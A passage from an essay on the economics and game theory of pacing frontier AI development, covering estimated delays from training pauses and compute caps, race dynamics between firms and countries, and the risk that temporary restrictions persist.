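The theorem is a good argument for a limit that changes with the evidence, instead of a fixed ban or a tax, but it doesn't determine how high the limit should be. A regulator who thought the danger was tiny could set it so high that it never affected anyone. The theorem also assumes a single company and a regulator who acts only for society, so it leaves out rivals and politics.

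### What six weeks buys

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its research continues.

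The delay would do correspondingly little harm. About 500,000 people die in three days, so even if AI could have saved all of them, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Anthropic might manage that if it used the six weeks to improve the security of its next model. Investors didn't seem worried. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

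Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and he proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests a stronger measure, in which companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share spent on capability research.

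| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year |

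These estimates come from members of the AI Futures Project, and Lifland stresses that the ranges around the medians are wide. The estimates also assume strict enforcement, for instance that the 60-to-90-day rule covers every small improvement to a model. They can still be roughly compared with the output lost to a delay. If AGI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would leave the economy 2 or 3 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been while the fast growth lasted, and a year's delay would leave it about 7 percent smaller.

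Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting system. Lifland agrees that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He disagrees with Amodei, who he thinks implies that the United States could make the risk very small mostly on its own. If Lifland is right, a short delay by itself reduces the risk less than its supporters hope, and the losses from a long enough delay are much larger than those in the table.

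### How long rivals would allow

Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down until the next company or country catches up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, close to Sacks's estimate of six to nine. The project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A 15 percent cap would therefore use up roughly all of the United States' lead.

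Supporters of acceleration can answer that the United States should move faster now to gain a longer lead, and use the extra time for safety work later. This would work if rivals kept their present pace. Carlsmith points out that if everyone races for such a lead, nobody may end up with much of one.

Competition between companies makes the problem worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom if someone reaches AGI rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the result to be worse for them than if nobody built AGI. A firm may reason that a rival will build it anyway and that coming second is worse still.

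In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. So more investment won't necessarily improve safety, as supporters of acceleration might assume, or add danger, as their opponents might. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public project can improve welfare in some cases. But mergers would also concentrate power in fewer companies, which is part of what Sacks fears from regulation.

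People often describe the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts this. In his example, the probability of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing is then the better choice for your country if the rival is going to rush, but otherwise it raises everyone's risk of extinction, including your own, by 40 percentage points.

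A simple calculation shows when restraint is worthwhile. Count extinction as 0, a world led by your own country as 1 and a world led by the rival as a. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5. Holding back as well is worth

0.9 × (1 + a) / 2

if neither country ends up in charge. This is more than 0.5 as long as a is above 0.11. So even a government that thought a world led by its rival would be only an eighth as good as one it led itself should prefer to slow down together. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same, so a government that loudly assumes its rival will race makes a race more likely.

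An agreement to slow down requires both the US and Chinese governments to believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a country that doesn't believe in it will race anyway and may not want an agreement. China's dismissal of the call for pacing and Trump's hostility to limits may be partly bargaining, but they give neither side much reason to trust the other.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This plan risks the American lead over China. If the talks lasted eight months and failed, most of the time available for safety research later would be gone, although researchers could also do safety work during the talks.

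An agreement would also be hard to maintain. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, but they can't easily tell whether researchers have found a better algorithm. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement becomes more dangerous. Carlsmith also worries that an international body strong enough to enforce the agreement could concentrate too much power, or that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage. He still wants countries to try, but accepts that these dangers could sometimes outweigh a significant risk from AI itself.

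### Slowing down for the sake of growth

Someone who cares only about growth might still support pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) summarizes the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A steady pace could bring the benefits of AI sooner than a rush that ends in an accident and a public backlash.

Nuclear power is a possible precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American companies didn't start building another reactor for more than thirty years. Rising costs had already led them to cancel many orders, so the accident wasn't the only cause. But the episode shows how long an industry can stagnate after losing public trust, even when an accident kills nobody.

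The argument for pacing holds even if extinction is unlikely. Suppose that pacing delays AGI by six months, and that without it a serious accident might lead governments to halt AI for ten years. In terms of lost time alone, pacing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a halt by more than 5 percentage points. The longer the expected halt, the smaller the reduction needed to justify pacing.

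The two sides may also disagree about what counts as fast. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that many opponents of the July letter imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards but much slower than the letter's supporters expect. Even if frontier development were paced, it might move as quickly as some of these opponents want.

The usual reply is that restrictions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. Because the rule limited speed rather than noise, it also ruled out quieter designs, and it stayed in force for more than fifty years. Agencies and companies get used to a rule, some of them profit from it, and few voters notice the inventions it prevents.

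Even a small chance that a temporary restraint lasts much longer than planned could change whether it is worthwhile. If a one-year restraint has a 10 percent chance of lasting 20 years and otherwise ends on time, the expected delay is 2.9 years. Unless the restraint also prevents a catastrophe or a long halt, the expected loss from delay is nearly three times what its supporters intended.

Governments could set an end date for a limit on AI development, or relax the limit automatically when models pass agreed safety tests. A rule based on tests is less likely to repeat the mistake of the supersonic ban, because a company with a safer design could go faster. But somebody has to judge the tests, and officials would be biased toward delay because they will get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for holding back a useful one. An end date avoids that bias, but the limit might expire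 before researchers have made the next models safe.
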